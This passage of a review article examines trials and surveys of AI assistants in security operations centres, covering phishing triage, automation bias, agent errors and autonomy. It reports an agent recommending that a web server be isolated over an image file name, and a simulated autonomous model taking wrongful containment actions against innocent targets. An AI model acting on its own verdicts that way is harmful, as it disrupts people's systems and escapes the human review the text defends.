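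*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which participants from outside Microsoft summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote a report and chose a response. Half of them had Copilot. Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO* reports that security professionals in its trials were 7 per cent more accurate and 22 per cent faster with generative AI, and that 97 per cent would use the tools again.

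The 2024 trial randomly assigned analysts to use Copilot, which is a strength because the keenest or most skilled could not choose it. But the trial tested tasks for which Copilot has dedicated features, so the results are a poor guide to how much time it saves over a whole shift.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a second trial, in which 167 outside analysts judged 25 emails each. Of these analysts, 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had labeled malicious listed first. The other 59 received the emails in that same order but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

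The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes to see how analysts would react. Each analyst's queue contained one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

The main result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, is partly a calculation. It assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never see the emails it judges harmless, although in the trial they reviewed every email. If 11 of 93 emails are malicious and the agent hides the other 82, an analyst can find every attack by reading 12 per cent of the emails. Bono attributes 83 per cent of the gain to this filtering and 17 per cent to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

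The gain falls to 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails are malicious and the agent is less accurate. In that calculation, the agent catches 80 per cent of attacks, and 80 per cent of the emails it flags are malicious. Bono says these figures are close to Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples. The agent would close one attack in five without anyone looking at it. Analysts relying on it would find 70 per cent of all attacks, compared with 79 per cent for analysts working alone, though this difference was not statistically significant.

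The sample also limits the results, since it included only 11 malicious emails, all from one company. Bono, who works for Microsoft, excluded 13 participants with very low scores but reports that this did not change the overall findings.

### When the agent calls an attack harmless

The planted mistakes show how the agent's verdicts influenced the analysts who saw them.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' judgement | With verdicts | Without agent |
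|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, labelled malicious | Correctly called malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | Correctly called harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, labelled malicious | Wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, labelled harmless | Wrongly called harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the agent called an attack harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as those who worked alone (about 26 of 56, compared with about 9 of 52). Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that analysts missed three times as many attacks when a neural network told them the activity was safe. The figure probably comes from this trial.

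The analysts who worked alone missed fewer of these attacks partly because they were more suspicious of all emails. They called 35 per cent of ordinary harmless emails malicious, while analysts who saw the verdicts did so for 14 per cent. A "harmless" label made analysts more likely to accept an email, whether or not the label was right.

Accepting the label was also a reasonable choice under the trial's rules. Participants knew that about 95 per cent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. They earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, so calling an email malicious raised their expected score only if they thought the chance of an attack was above 20 per cent (4p > 1 − p). They also earned more for working quickly. A SOC that fears missed attacks would want its analysts to escalate emails at a much lower probability of attack.

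This tendency to accept a machine's answer is called automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it among experts doing a task from their own job than among casual online workers doing an unfamiliar one. The phishing trial suggests that expertise does not fully protect against it, since the participants were security analysts doing routine work.

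Bono draws a different conclusion from the same result. If analysts usually agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts, there is little point in showing them those emails. The trial's figures give a rough idea of what this policy saves and what it costs:

1. Suppose staff report 930 emails, including 110 attacks, and the agent has the lower accuracy described above. It flags 88 attacks and 22 harmless emails.
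2. It closes the other 820 emails, including 22 attacks.
3. Analysts who reviewed those 820 would catch about 12 of the 22 attacks. At the trial's pace of about 1.8 minutes per email, this would take 25 hours.
4. They would also raise about 110 false alarms.

Finding each extra attack would therefore take about two hours of reading, plus the time spent on false alarms. Many SOCs would decide against that for ordinary phishing, but a bank might not. Analysts could instead check a random sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. This would take less time and at least let the SOC estimate how many attacks the agent was closing.

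### A 59 per cent time saving in Tallinn

Yusifbayli tested Security Copilot independently of Microsoft, with nine volunteer analysts and a simulated company network of more than 15 machines. Each analyst investigated up to five incidents by hand and up to five with Copilot. They used the same template for both, recording who was involved, what happened, when, where, why and how.

The 42 investigations done by hand took 1,140 minutes in total, and the 42 done with Copilot took 469. The average time fell by 59 per cent, from about 27 minutes to 11.

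The true saving may be smaller, because analysts worked on the same or similar incidents in both rounds and seem to have done the manual round first. They may have been faster with Copilot partly because they knew what to look for. The incident counts the thesis gives for each analyst also add up to 38 per round, not 42.

The bigger gap is that the study doesn't report how accurate the analysts were. Yusifbayli planned to compare their conclusions with the known answers but reports only their opinions of Copilot, so a quick wrong answer would have counted as time saved. On average, the analysts rated Copilot 4.2 out of 5 for helping them classify incidents correctly and 3.4 for increasing their confidence that an analysis was complete. One commented, "It's fast, but it's not always right yet."

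Analysts also had to learn how to word their questions to Copilot, and four of the nine used another AI tool, such as ChatGPT, to help. Cost was another concern because Microsoft billed for computing capacity by the full hour, even if the analysts used little of it. Microsoft's *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense* says the company now includes Security Copilot in its Microsoft 365 E5 subscription, which should make it easier for existing E5 customers to try.

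### An assistant for a university SOC

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC that employs students, then built an assistant for the tasks they found most tedious.

Much of the work was moving information between unconnected tools. An alert might show only the university's public internet address. The analyst then had to find the internal address in one log, the device in another and its owner in a staff directory.

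The researchers' assistant is a ReAct agent that can search all these sources and draft a report. It runs gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on the SOC's own computers so that sensitive records stay there. In one real case, it confirmed that a device was contacting a known malicious site, identified the owner and recommended isolating the device.

In another case the agent made a serious mistake. The alert reported a possible SQL injection, an attempt to slip database commands into a request to a web server. The agent classified the request as an attack based on the alert's name and the sender's bad reputation, and recommended isolating the server. An analyst then told it to examine the request itself. The request was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the word "reverse" had set off the alert. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

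The correction depended on an analyst who knew what to check. An agent allowed to act on its own advice could have taken a web server offline because of the name of a picture. The agent's published instructions now tell it to inspect the content of requests and not to rely too heavily on reputation scores.

The researchers timed themselves on eight real tickets, handling each once by hand and once with the agent. They alternated which came first.

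| Order | Tickets | Average by hand | Average with agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first | 4 | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 56% |
| Agent first | 4 | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 4% |
| All | 8 | 13.1 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 36% |

Most of the apparent saving depends on the order in which analysts used the two methods. They worked faster the second time they saw a ticket, whichever method they used. On first attempts alone, analysts averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37 per cent, although those attempts were on different tickets. Familiarity with the tickets could also explain part of the saving in Tallinn.

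Banstola and colleagues report a time saving of about 40 per cent, which matches the average for the seven tickets on which the agent saved time. Including the eighth ticket, which took longer with the agent, lowers the average to 30 per cent. On that ticket, the researcher had to decode some data by hand, and the agent could not help. The two people who timed the work had also built the agent, so Banstola and colleagues rightly treat the results as a sign that the approach is feasible rather than as proof of a particular saving.

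### Three tools for a company's SOC

*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, from the same workshop, describes a similar project in a company. Two graduate students spent six months with its security team, which worked entirely remotely. The students demonstrated a simple assistant, asked staff what would help, and then handled alerts themselves.

The requests depended on people's jobs. The SOC director wanted help finding machines that were missing from the monitoring system or running outdated software. The legal team wanted a faster way to establish the cause of a serious incident, which is tiring work that several teams do together under time pressure. The analysts wanted to spend less time comparing spreadsheets and databases.

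The students found log searches difficult to write because the monitoring product had its own query language, though nobody asked for help with them. The vendor's AI tool for writing queries was of limited use because the company did not let the vendor see some of the relevant data.

The students and analysts developed three tools together, and each ran into a different problem:

- **Root cause analysis:** This tool reads an incident's alerts and logs and drafts an account of what happened, its cause and the necessary repairs. The company had few past reports to test it against, because it usually wrote them only after severe incidents.
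- **Asset discovery:** This agent looks for machines that have stopped reporting to the monitoring system and drafts an email to each owner for a member of staff to approve. Progress slowed when regular meetings stopped, partly because the analysts involved were also working for another team.
- **Query builder:** This tool retrieves examples of useful searches and adapts them. It needed analysts to write down procedures they normally kept in their heads, and they made little progress until the SOC director required it.

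At first, many analysts did not know how to use the tools properly or which data the tools could access. The students improved the interface and let analysts add their own information. A month after the students left, two of the three analysts contacted said that the tools were still in use. One said, "We use these things, when we need to use it."

These results are encouraging, since SOCs often abandon tools that outsiders build. They show that analysts accepted the tools, but Hahn and colleagues did not measure whether the tools made investigations faster or more accurate. The analysts may also have been kind to students they had worked with for months.

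The project also found that analysts spent a lot of time waiting for employees to confirm whether suspicious activity was theirs. A faster model cannot remove this delay. In the payroll case, for example, the analyst would still have to wait for the clerk to answer her phone. An assistant could reduce the number of such calls, though, and one analyst said that better queries were already doing so.

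### What analysts ask and what they refuse to delegate

Both workshop papers cite a study by Singh and colleagues, who examined more than 3,000 questions that 45 SOC analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mainly asked it to explain commands, interpret log data, summarise text and write scripts, and rarely asked it to make decisions. This record is useful because it shows how analysts used the model without relying on their own accounts, as surveys and interviews do.

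*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat news, but most rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They said the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation.

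The interviewees blamed these problems less on the models than on their own SOCs' lack of readiness to use them well. They also worried that people would rely on the models too much. SOC staff usually complain about false alarms, but these practitioners became more worried about missed attacks as they delegated more work to a model. Most were still keen to adopt the technology, partly because they felt competition left them little choice.

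Thurner and colleagues interviewed only people who had already used language models, so the sample probably leaves out some of the strongest sceptics. Some of the interviews also predate the current models.

Surveys suggest that adoption has continued to grow despite these doubts. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) cites a November survey by Dropzone AI, which sells this kind of software. In that survey, 39 per cent of respondents used AI in full production for work such as incident response, and the same share used it for autonomous investigations. A Dropzone AI executive told Kelly that teams still face trade-offs in using it.

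Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from half a year earlier, but 63 per cent reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, including false positives and confident wrong answers. In Kiteworks' *2026 Survey*, two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said this had happened more than 20 times.

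Long-term reliance may also weaken the skills analysts need to catch such errors. The automation company Swimlane surveyed 500 security workers in the US and UK. Most found their work more satisfying with AI, including those who said it was holding back their skill growth (Zorz, 2026, *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*). Job satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether analysts are learning to work without the tool.

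### The dispute over autonomy

Supporters of more autonomy point first to the number of alerts. Brett Candon, a vice-president at Dropzone AI, described the problem to Kelly as "too many alerts, not enough humans". In his company's survey, 55 per cent of alerts were never investigated, and only 2 per cent of organisations fully investigated every alert.

If these figures are roughly right, comparing an agent with a careful analyst is often misleading. Among alerts that nobody would otherwise have read, an agent that misses one attack in five still finds the other four. The argument is much weaker for alerts that analysts already review, because the agent's judgement could replace a better one. Antipov also gives a reason to be cautious about such figures. A similar survey by Vectra AI found that 63 per cent of alerts went unaddressed, but that number came from people's answers rather than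 system records, and Vectra AI sells detection tools.

Supporters also point to speed and consistency. Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar (2025) write in *Charting the Future of SOC*, a Microsoft post about building autonomous agents, that "Speed, precision, and consistency matter more than ever". Automatic containment was faster in Canale's simulated company but stopped fewer attacks.

| | A person reviews every alert | The model acts when confident |
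|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained (of 73) | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic version contained fewer attacks because the model wrongly closed some alerts as harmless. It also took 16 containment actions a day, 2 of them against innocent targets, including an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence from 80 to 95 per cent still left 1.3 wrongful actions a day out of 14. The reviewers' delays were simulated, and the two median times cover different sets of attacks, so the exact difference in speed is uncertain. Canale would limit automatic action to cases where the model is highly confident and a mistake would do little damage.

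Antipov argues for limits on agents mainly because they may lack the information they need. The same suspicious activity calls for different responses on an employee's laptop, a backup server and a payment system. An agent can tell these machines apart only if the company keeps an accurate list of its machines, what they do and who is responsible for them. If administrators install software without recording it, the agent cannot distinguish their work from an intruder's. Antipov would let an agent investigate by itself within set limits, but would put stricter limits on blocking systems, removing employees' access and ending investigations.

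Accountability is another reason to require approval. The security company Rapid7 asks, "Who is accountable when something is wrong?" In its survey, 92 per cent of respondents said AI enhances analysts rather than replacing them, but 41 per cent were worried about relying on it too much.

Those who favour approval can treat over-reliance as a reason to keep people closely involved, while Bono sees it as a reason to stop asking them to review emails that the agent has judged harmless. The phishing trial suggests that approval is a weak safeguard if the person sees the agent's verdict first and has a reason to hurry. Analysts in that position accepted nearly half of the wrong "harmless" verdicts and more than half of the wrong "malicious" ones. Approval is more likely to help if analysts check the agent's verdict against the evidence. In the case of the supposed SQL injection, the verdict changed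 only after the analyst told the agent to examine the request itself.

Reviewing every decision this way would take too long, so a SOC has to choose which ones need it. Antipov distinguishes closing a single alert from closing an investigation. In the payroll case, an agent might reasonably close an alert about a large transfer that turned out to be a routine backup, but it should not be able to close the investigation until someone has explained the scheduled task on the clerk's PC.
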